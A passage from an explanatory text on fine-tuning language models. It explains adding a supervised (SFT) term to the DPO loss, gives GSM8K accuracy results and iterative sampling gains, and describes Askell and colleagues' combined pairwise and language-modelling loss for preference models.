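The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response. Pang and colleagues used

$$L=L_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{T_c}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x),$$

where $T_c$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the SFT term. In the example with three possible responses, treating each as a single token and setting $\alpha=1$ gives a combined loss of 1.90 before training, 1.08 for result A and 2.46 for result B. The combined loss favours the result in which the chosen response becomes more likely.

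The balance between the terms changes during training. For a chosen response of 100 tokens, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, DPO starts by pushing the chosen log-probability up and the rejected one down with a strength of 0.05 each. The SFT term adds 0.01 to the upward push. When $\Delta$ reaches 3, DPO's push has shrunk to about 0.005 while the SFT term still contributes 0.01, so the model is then mostly learning to imitate the chosen response.

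Pang and colleagues compared the combined loss with its parts on GSM8K. Every method started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, which had an accuracy of 55.6%.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT on the dataset's written solutions | 63.5% |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1% |
| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO with the SFT term | 73.1% |

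The combination beat either loss alone by a wide margin. Running SFT first didn't make the added term unnecessary, because DPO then made the chosen solutions less likely again. SFT alone raised the log-probabilities of incorrect solutions almost as much as those of correct ones, presumably because they share much of their style and many of their steps. With both losses, correct solutions became more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

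The experiment also separates the effect of fresh samples from the effect of more data. When Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs from the original model, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.8%. Training for a second round on new pairs sampled from the improved model raised it to 78.0% instead. Two further rounds raised it to 81.6%, with smaller gains each time. DPO can therefore get some of the advantage that reinforcement learning gets from sampling if developers sample new pairs from the model as it improves.

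Developers can now use the combined loss without writing their own code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the setting for it in Hugging Face's TRL library, with equal weights on the two terms. Equal weights won't suit every dataset. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, imitating weak chosen responses lowered the larger Llama model's score by almost 8 points, so an SFT term would probably have worked against DPO there. The SFT term makes most sense when the chosen response is better than what the model usually writes, as with the correct maths solutions.

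Adding an SFT term also only partly fixes displacement. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised the refusal rate more. If both responses in a pair are refusals, the SFT term can keep the chosen one likely, but the pair still carries little information about when to refuse. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes the problem to the loss itself, because lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce the loss even when the chosen response's probability also falls.

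Askell and colleagues had already combined the two losses in 2021 for a different purpose. Human comparisons were scarce, so they first trained their preference models on millions of public pairs. These included 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers ranked mainly by upvotes, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism. The loss was

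$$L=\lambda L_{\mathrm{pair}}+\mu L_{\mathrm{LM}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the language-modelling loss on the better text, with no mask on the prompt, and both weights were 1.

They then fine-tuned the models on smaller sets of comparisons. Earlier training on public pairs with the pairwise loss alone helped when the later dataset was very small, but with more data the model ended up worse than one that had skipped the earlier stage. Using the language-modelling loss alone in that stage made almost no difference. Using both losses consistently reduced the number of comparisons the model needed.

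Likelihood displacement can't explain this gain, because a preference model outputs a score and nobody generates text from its probabilities. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the pairwise loss can rely on trivial features, such as length or the frequency of certain tokens, which don't carry over to other tasks. In their view, also training it to predict the text forces it to keep representing the text's content. They didn't test this explanation directly, and they measured only how well the models ranked responses, not whether a chatbot trained on the models' scores would improve.
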